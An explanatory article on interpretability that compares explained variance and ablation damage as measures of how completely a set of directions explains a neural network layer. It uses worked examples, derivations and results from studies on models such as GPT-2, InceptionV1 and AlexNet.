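# Explained variance and ablation impact as measures of how complete a neural network explanation is

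## What the two measures are

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer below, transforms it and passes a new list on. The numbers in the new list are the layer's activations, and the unit that produces each number is a neuron. Interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, often explain a layer by describing parts of it in words. For example, they might say that one neuron responds to curves, or that a combination of neurons responds to French text. These descriptions nearly always cover only part of the layer, and researchers commonly use two measures to tell how much is left out. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the described parts reproduce. Ablation impact is the performance that the network loses when a researcher removes those parts.

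### Activations as points in a space

A layer with $d$ neurons produces $d$ numbers for every input. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a $d$-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A thousand photographs give a thousand points, and how the points are spread out reflects which differences between the photographs change the layer's activations.

In practice, researchers work from a sample of the cloud. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1. A layer in such a network computes a separate list of activations at each position in the image. They kept one list per photograph, from a random position, because always using the centre would have biased the sample towards whatever usually appears in the middle of a picture. This produced a table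 with a million rows and one column per channel (the equivalent of a neuron in this kind of layer). A table like this is enough to calculate explained variance, but measuring ablation impact also requires running the network.

An explanation of the layer is then a chosen set of directions in activation space, called basis vectors, and a description of how the input changes as the activations move along each one. The simplest choice is the neurons themselves, which are the axes of the space. Other choices combine neurons, such as principal components (defined below) or features that a second model has learned. The word "basis" is a little loose here, since a set of learned features can contain far more directions than the space has dimensions.

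### Why an explanation should be both complete and understandable

Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, judge an explanation by its interpretability and its completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow and uses terms that person understands. It is complete to the extent that it describes the system accurately, and is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

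Completeness alone is easy to get. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, point out that the most complete explanation of a layer is the equation for its forward pass. For a whole network on one input, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a "straightforward explanation", a trace of every step of the computation, which amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. But people can't learn anything from reading explanations this long. ResNet, a widely used image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to Gilpin and colleagues. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers already have all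 the low-level causal facts about a network, but that those facts do not produce understanding.

It is also easy to make an explanation interpretable without making it complete, and this is more dangerous. People prefer simple descriptions, and Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that judging explanations by human approval can reward persuasive systems over transparent ones. A short list of directions with appealing labels may account for very little of the network, and a reader couldn't tell this from the labels, so completeness needs a separate number.

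Explained variance and ablation damage are stand-ins for completeness that a computer can calculate. Neither measures completeness exactly as Gilpin and colleagues define it, because neither tests whether a person who has the explanation can predict what the network will do. In work on attribution methods, "completeness" means a different property, that the scores given to the parts of an input sum to the network's output, measured from a baseline.

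### Variance, principal components and the explained variance ratio

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the sampled activation vectors and $\bar a$ their mean. The total variance is the average squared distance of the points from the mean,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert a_i - \bar a \rVert^2,$$

which equals the sum of the variances of the individual neurons. The variance along one direction, given by a vector $v$ of length one, is the average of $(v \cdot (a_i - \bar a))^2$.

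The first principal component (PC) is the direction along which this variance is largest. The next is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and the procedure continues until there are $d$ of them. Write $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ for their variances. Finding the PCs only rotates the axes, so the $\lambda$s still add up to the total variance. The cumulative explained variance ratio of the top $k$ components is

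$$\mathrm{EV}(k) = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

The same formula works for neurons, with the variance of each neuron in place of each $\lambda$.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations on four inputs are (9, 9), (3, 3), (7, 5) and (5, 7). The mean is (6, 6). Each neuron has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5, so the total variance is 10 and either neuron alone explains 50% of it. The variance is 9 along the diagonal on which both neurons rise together and 1 along the perpendicular diagonal, so the first principal component explains 90%.

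The procedure selects the top $k$ PCs to explain the most variance of any $k$ perpendicular directions, so they explain at least as much as any $k$ neurons in every network. We therefore learn about a particular network only from the size of the gap, which shows how strongly its neurons vary together.

For directions that are not perpendicular, variances no longer simply add. The general definition compares each activation with its reconstruction $\hat a_i$ from the chosen set:

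$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \hat a_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert a_i - \bar a \rVert^2}.$$

The fraction being subtracted is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Unlike the simpler ratio, this version shows that explained variance depends on the rule for rebuilding the activations as well as on the directions. In the two-neuron example, the neurons tend to rise together, so neuron 2 can be estimated from neuron 1. The best straight-line estimate cuts the variance left in neuron 2 from 5 to 1.8, which raises the explained variance of neuron 1 from 50% to 82%.

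### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction, a researcher stops the forward pass at the layer, overwrites the activation's coordinate along that direction, and lets the rest of the network run on the altered activation. With $v$ as the direction and $c$ as the replacement value,

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + c\,v.$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the damage as $\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\text{ablated model}) - \mathcal{P}(\text{full model})$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the average loss on some task. Their loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the full model's, while a common alternative compares them with the correct answers. The choice matters a little because an ablation that repairs some of the network's mistakes counts as damage under the first loss and as an improvement under the second.

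Removing one direction at a time gives one number per direction. To judge a whole set, researchers remove directions cumulatively and plot the remaining accuracy against the number removed. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and ends near chance, once nothing in the layer varies with the input. Morcos and colleagues drew such curves for neurons, and Dey and colleagues for both neurons and PCs.

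The order of removal determines what the curve tests. If the highest-variance components are removed first, a steep early drop in accuracy means that the network needs them. If the lowest-variance components are removed first, a long flat stretch means that the network hardly needs them, and the point where accuracy drops shows roughly how many of the high-variance components it does need.

The keep-only test measures whether a chosen set of components is enough by itself, by ablating all the others and measuring the performance that remains. For perpendicular directions, this gives the bottom-first curve, plotted by the number of components kept instead of the number removed, because removing the lowest $d-k$ components leaves exactly the top $k$. Researchers also use the test on components other than PCs. Circuit discovery, as Li and Janson describe it, aims to find a small set of connections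 that preserves the model's performance on a task when every other connection is ablated. Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for concept vectors is a keep-only test with a newly trained readout.

Removal and keep-only can disagree, usually because of redundancy. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for pictures of dogs and 0 otherwise, and the next layer outputs "dog" if either is on. Setting just one of them to zero doesn't change the result, so each looks useless when removed alone. Yet either is sufficient on its own, and the network fails when both are removed. A flat start to an ablation curve is therefore weak evidence that the removed directions carry nothing the network uses. The opposite disagreement occurs when the network needs two directions jointly, so that it fails if either is removed, but keeping only one does not help.

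### What to put in the gap

The formula for ablation does not specify the replacement value $c$. Zero ablation sets $c$ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the average coordinate over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the coordinate from a different, randomly drawn input.

These choices move the activations by different distances. If the coordinate has mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared displacement is $\sigma^2$ under mean ablation, $\sigma^2 + m^2$ under zero ablation and $2\sigma^2$ under resampling. Along the main diagonal of the two-neuron example, $\sigma^2$ is 9 and $m^2$ is 72, so the three displacements are 9, 81 and 18. Zeroing that direction turns the activation (7, 5) into (1, −1), although neuron 2 never went below 3 on any input. Mean ablation leaves (7, 5) unchanged. Displacement is not a measure of damage, but it shows that the methods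 should roughly agree only when coordinates are centred on zero.

Zero is not inherently a neutral value for a network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains how zeroing can therefore disrupt a network. The components of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, all read from and write to one running total, the residual stream. Zeroing a component that is irrelevant to the task can still shift that total so far that later, relevant components receive inputs unlike their usual ones. In that paper's experiments, zero ablation was so disruptive that the kept sub-model needed more components to perform well. The result of a keep-only test thus also depends on which values replace the outputs of the removed components.

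Li and Janson split the damage into two effects. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from false information that the replacement value inserts, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects how important the component is. To reduce spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average damage of a mixture cannot be lower than the damage of the best constant.

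Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage the standard methods find for a typical component is an artefact of the replacement. The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

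*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) makes a broader comparison. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. The researchers ablated randomly chosen neurons in these heads, 10% at a time until none remained, and measured accuracy at each step. They did this in three language models (OPT, Mistral and RoBERTa) and one image classifier (ViT). Besides zero, mean and resample ablation, they tested peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most frequent value. With half the neurons ablated, accuracy in per cent was as follows.

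| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |
| Resample (random characters or pixels) | 25.97 | 27.01 | 18.57 | 39.29 |

In Mistral, ablating half the neurons lowers accuracy by about 10 points or about 33, depending only on what replaces their activations. The differences between zero, mean and peak ablation are much smaller, and in ViT they fall within the variation between random selections of neurons. That fits the displacement argument, since Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Resampling did poorly in their tests, but they took replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated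 text, whereas Li and Janson took theirs from other sentences of the same task. No single method was best in every case. With 90% of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa's accuracy was 6.37% under peak ablation and 11.20% under zero ablation.

The choice of replacement value sometimes barely matters. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), which damages a model's weights instead of its activations, replacing the weights with their overall mean gave almost the same result as replacing them with zero, because the mean was tiny compared with the weights. The mean of a model's activations isn't guaranteed to be this small, so an ablation result is hard to interpret without knowing the replacement method.

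### Encoded and used

Explained variance is evidence about what a layer encodes, while ablation is evidence about what the rest of the network uses. A layer can carry information that later layers don't use, for instance as a by-product of computing something else. This information adds to the variance of the activations without affecting any answer.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have dimensions, offer a finer scale. They distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, meaning some property of the input that the network may represent:

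- L1, representation: some decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them.
- L2, accessibility: a decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.
- L3, identification: samples of activations suffice to recover the feature's own direction.
- L4, functional substitution: the network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations.
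- L5, causal deployment: intervening on the feature, by ablation or otherwise, changes behaviour through the claimed pathway.
- L6, mechanistic faithfulness: the account correctly predicts the outcome of changes that played no part in fitting it.

They do not intend a ladder on which each rung implies those below.

Explained variance belongs at the low end, but only loosely, because L1 and L2 concern a particular feature while explained variance is a total over the whole cloud of points. A set of directions that explains 100% of the variance has kept everything the layer encodes about the sampled inputs, but one that explains 90% may have lost a given feature entirely if that feature lies in the other 10%. A high figure also doesn't establish L3. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. In one setting,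 sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match among the learned ones.

The keep-only test corresponds to L4, since it replaces the activations with a partial copy and checks the behaviour. Shi and colleagues list ablation among the interventions at L5, but damage alone does not meet their condition "through the claimed pathway". If most of the damage is spoofing, the inserted value caused the network to fail, and the result shows little about the value it replaced. Neither measure reaches L6.

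A part of a vector that holds little of its variance can still strongly affect a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report in which Gurnee and colleagues split a language model's internal vector for a concept into a small part, built from directions to which the model's output is especially sensitive, and the remainder. The small part held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, had that effect in 5% of trials. The models are proprietary and Shi and colleagues identified no replication, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

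## When explained variance predicts ablation damage

The simplest network in which a low-variance direction can control the output is a layer followed by a single weighted sum. In this network, the damage from ablating a direction equals the variance of the activations along it multiplied by the square of the output's sensitivity to it. Explained variance includes only the first factor, so it predicts damage well when the output is about equally sensitive to every direction and can fail badly otherwise.

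### A linear readout

Let the output be $y = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activation vector and $w$ holds the readout weights. Mean-ablating a direction $v$ of length one takes away the activation's deviation from the mean along $v$, so the output changes by

$$y' - y = -\,\big(v \cdot (a - \bar a)\big)\,(w \cdot v).$$

The factor $w \cdot v$ is the sensitivity, and it is the same for every input. Squaring the change and averaging over inputs turns the other factor into the variance along $v$. For a principal component with variance $\lambda$, this gives

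$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y' - y)^2\big] = \lambda\,(w \cdot v)^2.$$

This equals the damage if the loss is the squared difference between the ablated and intact outputs. It also equals the damage measured against the correct answers if $w$ is a least-squares fit to them, because the errors of such a fit are uncorrelated with the activations.

Now remove a whole set $S$ of perpendicular directions. Write $z_j$ for the activation's deviation along direction $j$, $\lambda_j$ for its variance and $s_j = w \cdot v_j$ for its sensitivity. The mean-square change is

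$$\sum_{j \in S} \lambda_j s_j^2 \;+\; \sum_{\substack{i, j \in S \\ i \neq j}} s_i s_j \,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, z_j).$$

Principal components are uncorrelated, so the second sum is zero and the separate effects add up. Each component then accounts for a fixed share of the output's variance, regardless of the order in which the components are removed.

Neurons are usually correlated, and the effects of ablating them need not add up. The two neurons in the earlier example each have variance 5, and their covariance is 4. If the output is their sum, ablating either one changes the output by a mean square of 5, but ablating both changes it by 18. If the output is their difference, ablating either one still changes it by 5, but ablating both changes it by only 2. The first principal component, which explains 90% of the variance, accounts for the entire effect in the first network and none of it in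 the second. The activations are identical in both, so no analysis of the activations alone could distinguish the networks.

A layer with three principal components shows how far the two measures can diverge.

| Component | Variance | Share of variance | Readout weight | Mean-square effect | Share of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8% | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
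| 3 | 1 | 1.0% | 3 | 9 | 90% |

The first two components explain 99% of the variance, but in a keep-only test they reproduce only 10% of the output's variance. Suppose the three coordinates are Gaussian and the network answers "yes" whenever $y$ is above its average. Keeping only the first two components then preserves the network's answer on about 60% of inputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

High explained variance limits the damage, but only loosely. Dropping every component after the first $k$ causes a mean squared change in the output of at most $\lambda_{k+1}\lVert w \rVert^2$. For dropping component 3 above, this limit is 9.25, nearly the output's total variance of 10.

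*Dynamical Mechanism of Sampling-based Stochastic Inference under Probabilistic Population Codes* (2021) describes a similar case, a network whose output is the inner product of its hidden activity with a readout vector. The first two principal components of that activity are nearly perpendicular to the readout vector and barely affect the variance of the output, while the third to fifth components affect it significantly.

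Engineers who simplify simulations of fluids have long had the same problem. According to Otto, Padovan and Rowley (2022), in *Model Reduction for Nonlinear Systems by Balanced Truncation*, small disturbances with little variance strongly influence how some flows develop, and simplified models built on principal components often leave out exactly these disturbances. Their remedy extends the product of variance and squared sensitivity to nonlinear functions. If $F$ is the function from activations to outputs, its sensitivity differs from point to point, so they average it in a matrix $W_g = \mathbb{E}[\nabla F\, \nabla F^\top]$. For Gaussian activations and a dropped set $S$ of principal components, their bound becomes

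$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(a) - \hat F(a) \rVert^2 \;\le\; \sum_{j \in S} \lambda_j \, \big(v_j^\top W_g\, v_j\big),$$

where $\hat F$ is the output averaged over the dropped coordinates. For a linear $F$ the two sides are equal. In general the right-hand side is only an upper limit, so a small product guarantees that the dropped components matter little, while a large one does not guarantee that they matter much. The guarantee also concerns the best possible estimate from the kept components. Mean ablation puts the average activation into the network instead of averaging the network's outputs, and it can do worse.

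### Rescaling a neuron

A neuron's variance also depends on the scale of its activation, which can often be changed without changing what the network computes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$ and its variance by $c^2$. Dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ then gives the next layer the same numbers as before, so the network computes the same function. Ablating the neuron also does the same damage, because the value that replaces its activation, whether its mean or its value on another input, is multiplied by $c$ too.

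In the earlier example of two neurons whose sum is the output, setting $c$ to 10 for neuron 1 raises that neuron's share of the variance from 50% to 99%. The first principal component moves from the diagonal to within five degrees of neuron 1's axis, and the variance it explains rises from 90% to 99.6%. Because the component now points in a different direction, ablating it accounts for about 90% of the effect on the output, down from 100%. Comparing the inputs and outputs of the two networks would not reveal any of these changes.

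The product of a coordinate's variance and the squared sensitivity to it is more informative than either quantity alone, because rescaling the coordinate leaves the product unchanged. Under the transformation rules given by Otto and colleagues, a rescaling that multiplies the variance by $c^2$ divides the squared sensitivity by $c^2$. Rescaling is one case of a wider problem described in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which argues that many different parameter settings implement a similar function, so a network's parameters and activations give an obscured view of its computation.

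Training partly constrains $c$. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, is lowest for a ReLU neuron when its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. A neuron with large incoming weights, which tends to have high variance, will then also have large outgoing weights. This is a reason to expect variance and importance to go together in many trained networks, though it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

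### A network that preserves distances

*On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) defines a completeness score that measures how much of a model's accuracy remains when the later layers receive only what a set of concept vectors preserves. Its appendix proves that the first $m$ principal components achieve the highest possible value of a squared-error version of this score under the following conditions.

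- The later layers preserve distances. If two activation vectors are some distance apart, their outputs are the same distance apart, so an error in rebuilding the activations becomes an equally large error in the output. Principal components minimise the first error and therefore also the second.
- The model's predictions are perfect, with probability 1 on the correct class for every input. Matching the model's output is then the same as matching the labels.
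- Each input has a single activation vector at the layer, which is not the case in most image models.
- The score of a concept is the plain inner product of the activation with the concept vector. The score that the authors use elsewhere also discards low values and rescales the rest.
- A linear map rebuilds the activations from the scores. The best such map is projection onto the chosen directions, which is what principal component analysis (PCA) assumes.

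The first condition, that the network preserves distances, matters most. In a linear network with several outputs and weight matrix $W$, the sensitivity to a direction $v$ is the length of $Wv$. If the network preserves distances, this length is 1 for every direction, so the effect of ablating a component equals its variance. A linear readout with fewer outputs than neurons can't meet this condition, because some directions must have no effect on the output.

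The first two conditions are even stricter together. If the correct class always gets probability 1 and the later layers preserve distances, then all inputs of a class must have the same activation vector, and the vectors of any two classes must be exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the classification is already finished at that layer. If the classes are also equally common, all the principal components with any variance have the same variance, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. A more useful result doesn't require perfect predictions. When the later layers preserve distances, principal components are the best directions for preserving the model's own output.

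Yeh and colleagues call their conditions "extremely stringent" and warn against relying on them. They note that tiny changes in a neural network's input can greatly change its output, so two activation vectors that are close together at one layer may produce very different outputs.

### Saturation, redundancy and cancellation

In a nonlinear network, variance and sensitivity can fail to predict damage even when a researcher knows the sensitivity exactly. One reason is saturation, where the output levels off at high or low values of a coordinate. Suppose the output is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of a coordinate $z$ that is 10 on half the inputs and −10 on the other half. The slope at both values is only about 0.000045, so the estimated damage, variance times squared slope, is about 0.0000002. But mean ablation sets $z$ to 0, which changes the output from nearly 0 or nearly 1 to 0.5.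 The actual mean-square change is about 0.25, over a million times the estimate. Changing the values of $z$ to 20 and −20 would quadruple its variance but barely change the damage. The bound from Otto and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because a coordinate with only two values is not Gaussian.

Nonlinearity also allows full redundancy, whereas in a linear readout, ablating a neuron that varies and has a non-zero weight always changes the output. The two identical dog neurons described earlier are an example of full redundancy, and PCA handles this particular case well. The two neurons always rise and fall together, so they form a single principal component, and ablating it removes both.

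Principal components can still be redundant, because uncorrelated variables can be dependent. Let $r$ be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let $u = \pm r$ and $v = \pm 2r$, each with its own random sign. The random signs make $u$ and $v$ uncorrelated, so they are the principal components of this small layer, and they explain 20% and 80% of its variance. Yet $|v|$ is always twice $|u|$, so each component determines the other's size. The table gives the mean-square change in three possible outputs when a researcher mean-ablates one or both components. A small ReLU network could compute any of the three outputs.

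| Output | Ablate $u$ | Ablate $v$ | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2u + v$ | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| $\max(2\lvert u\rvert, \lvert v\rvert)$ | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| $2\lvert u\rvert - \lvert v\rvert$ | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The linear output in the first row behaves as the derivation predicts. In the second row $u$ and $v$ are redundant, like the dog neurons. In the third row they cancel, so the output is always zero. Removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. An explanation that omitted both components would therefore be complete for this output, even though each looks important when removed alone. The explained variance is the same in every row.

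Sometimes components matter only in combination. In another example from Yeh and colleagues, a model outputs the exclusive-or of $m$ independent random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows all but one of the bits can only guess the output. With ten bits, nine explain 90% of the variance but have a completeness score of zero.

Cancellation can also occur in a linear network if the directions are not principal components. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study experiments that copy part of a language model's activation vector from one input into another and measure how far the answer moves. They prove that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole vector. Unlike the squares above, these effects can be negative, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole when the rest moves the answer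 in the opposite direction. In their two-dimensional example, the two inputs differ by $(1, 0)$ and the output's gradient is $(1, 1)$. Copying the whole difference moves the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between these two vectors moves it by 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular part moves it by −0.207.

If the gradient in this example is $(0, 1)$ instead, the difference between the inputs has no effect on the output, but copying the part along the halfway direction still moves the output by 0.5. The halfway direction mixes a direction that varies but has no influence, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call disconnected, with one that has influence but never varies, which they call dormant. Copying along the mixture pushes the activation in the dormant direction, where no real input would put it. Mean ablation has the same weakness, because an arbitrary direction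 can have both variance and sensitivity, and do damage when ablated, even if none of the layer's variation affects the output. PCA would separate the two directions here, and the product of variance and sensitivity would be zero for each.

Directions chosen to have large effects are especially prone to this problem. On a film-review task in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction in the last state before the output. They trained it so that copying the state's component along that direction from one input to another would push the second input's answer towards the first's. Copying this component moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state.

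### Choosing directions by variance and sensitivity together

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) extends PCA to account for the model's response to activations. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) bases PRCA on attribution methods, which divide a network's output score among the parts of its input or of a layer. PRCA computes a context vector $c$ for each activation vector $a$, describing how the output responds to small changes in $a$. The relevance of a direction $v$ for that input is $(v \cdot a)(v \cdot c)$. PRCA finds the perpendicular directions with the highest average relevance, which are the top eigenvectors of the matrix $\mathbb{E}[a c^\top + c a^\top]$. If $c$ were always equal to $a$, PRCA would reduce to PCA without subtracting the mean.

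Relevance differs from variance times squared sensitivity in two ways. It has a sign, so a direction that raises the score on half the inputs and lowers it on the rest can have an average relevance of zero. It also measures activations from zero rather than from their mean. With a linear readout, $c$ is $w$, and the relevance of $v$ is exactly the amount by which zero-ablating $v$ would lower the output. The matrix then depends only on the average activations, not on their spread. PRCA thus finds directions that raise the score of a given class, which suits its purpose of explaining why an image received that class.

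Chormai and colleagues tested single directions in four image classifiers, using seven Places365 classes for ResNet18 and 50 ImageNet classes for the other three. For each class, they took activations from 500 training images. They traced the relevance of the chosen direction back to the pixels, covered the image patch by patch, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how fast the class score fell. The results below use layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the score backwards through the network. Lower numbers mean a faster fall and so a better explanation.

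| Direction | VGG16 (TorchVision) | VGG16 (NetDissect) | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| First principal component | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| No restriction (whole layer) | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.28 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

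The PRCA direction had the best score of any single direction in every network, although in ResNet18 its lead over the first principal component and the best channel was well within the error. In NFNet-F0, the first principal component, which has the most variance, did worse than a random direction. In the first VGG16, the PRCA direction beat the whole layer, which Chormai and colleagues attribute to signals in the full layer that count against the class and hide some of the relevant features. The test removes parts of the picture instead of ablating directions in the network, so it shows that PRCA identifies the right pixels, but only indirectly that the network relies on the PRCA direction.

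The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) follows the product of variance and squared sensitivity more closely. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) constructs it in two stages.

1. They centre a layer's activations, rotate them onto their principal components and drop components with almost no variance. They then rescale the others to have variance 1.
2. They compute the gradient of every feature in the next layer with respect to every rescaled component, on every input, and stack the results in one large matrix. The singular value decomposition of this matrix gives a new set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. They drop directions with almost no effect and scale the rest by the size of their effect.

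The procedure starts at the final layer and works backwards. After the first stage, one unit along any component is one standard deviation, so the gradients in the second stage already include the variance. In the three-component example, the readout weights 0, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 1 and 3, whose squares are the mean-square effects in the table. Since there is only one output, LIB would keep a single direction, the one that determines $y$. The position along that direction reproduces the output perfectly, but the best linear reconstruction of the layer from it explains about 1.2% of the layer's variance. Rescaling neurons doesn't change the result, because the first stage removes their original scales.

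Bushnaq and colleagues first compared LIB with PCA on small networks. They trained five copies of a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In the final layer, PCA produced many features with no apparent influence on the output, and LIB produced none. In the middle layer, they inspected graphs of the connections between features and counted about 14 such features for PCA and 3 for LIB across the five copies. In the keep-only comparison, LIB usually needed slightly fewer features than PCA to keep accuracy above 99.9%, but the difference depended heavily on the copy.

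In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles, LIB concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. In a test of this interpretation, setting the coordinate along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The category accounted for only 54% of the variance along the direction, and much of the rest may have been noise that harmed the predictions.

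The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions mostly tracked a word's position in the text, and the others that the researchers examined were hard to interpret, much like those from PCA. With either basis, they could cut 80 to 95% of the connections between features in neighbouring layers while raising the loss by less than 0.1, and LIB's advantage was small and noisy. Its advantage in this test was more consistent in the smaller model TinyStories-1M. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), a summary by Apollo Research, which did the work, calls the outcome "mostly a negative result". These tests measured whether the directions were interpretable and sparsely connected, so the failure doesn't show that variance and sensitivity predict damage poorly in language models.

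Bushnaq and colleagues question their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. LIB, like PCA, can return at most one direction per dimension, so if a language model stores many more features than that, each direction will mix several features. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) later applies a related idea to the network's parameters instead of its activations. It looks for parameter directions that can be set to zero on some inputs without changing the result.

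## AlexNet: principal components against neurons

AlexNet is a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), which apply small filters across the whole image, followed by three fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3). Dey and colleagues (2025) compared the network's neurons with its principal components using explained variance and ablation. The principal components did better on both measures, and the researchers conclude that explanations of networks like AlexNet should avoid using neurons as a basis. But the two results are not independent evidence, because PCA picks directions for their variance, and removing more variance tends to do more damage.

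### How the comparison works

As in their InceptionV1 work, the researchers took one activation vector per ImageNet photograph. In convolutional layers, the vector came from a random position. A fully connected layer has no positions, so the vector covered all its neurons. They ran PCA on each layer's vectors and ranked both the components and the neurons by variance.

Dey and colleagues then calculated the cumulative explained variance ratio for each ranking. They also drew cumulative ablation curves, which show how often the network's top-scoring category was correct on ImageNet's validation images as more directions were removed. They removed directions both from highest variance to lowest and in the reverse order.

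They sampled activations before the ReLU, so the variance includes differences between negative values, which the next layer never receives. For example, if a neuron's values before the ReLU are Gaussian with mean −2 and variance 1, its variance after the ReLU is only about 0.006. Ranking neurons by variance before the ReLU could place this neuron as high as one that passes on most of its variation.

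### Forty-two components or 2,782 neurons

Explaining 80% of the variance in fc1 takes either the top 42 principal components or the 2,782 highest-variance neurons. In their earlier work on InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues needed about two minutes to interpret each direction by eye. At that rate, interpreting the 42 components would take under an hour and a half, and interpreting the 2,782 neurons would take about 93 hours.

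Explaining a given share of the variance never takes more PCs than neurons, so only the size of the gap is informative. If all 4,096 neurons in the layer had the same variance, explaining 80% of the total would take 3,277 of them. It takes 2,782, so the neurons' variances are only moderately uneven. It takes only 42 PCs, which means that the neurons vary together very strongly.

However, the count of 2,782 includes only each neuron's own variance. Correlated neurons can also be used to estimate one another, as the earlier two-neuron example showed, and the effect is much larger in a wide layer. Suppose each of 4,096 neurons has variance 1, of which 0.8 comes from a signal they all share and 0.2 from independent noise. The first principal component explains 80% of the total variance. If each neuron counts only for its own variance, 3,277 neurons are needed to explain as much. But 64 neurons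 are enough if a researcher also uses them to estimate the rest with the best linear formula.

The larger count is still fairer for an explanation made of separate descriptions, because a person reading about 64 neurons will not work out the other 4,032 by regression. But it is a poor guide to how much information a set of neurons carries. The gap between 42 and 2,782 therefore comes from describing neurons one at a time, and a small group of neurons in fc1 may hold much more of the layer's information than the count suggests.

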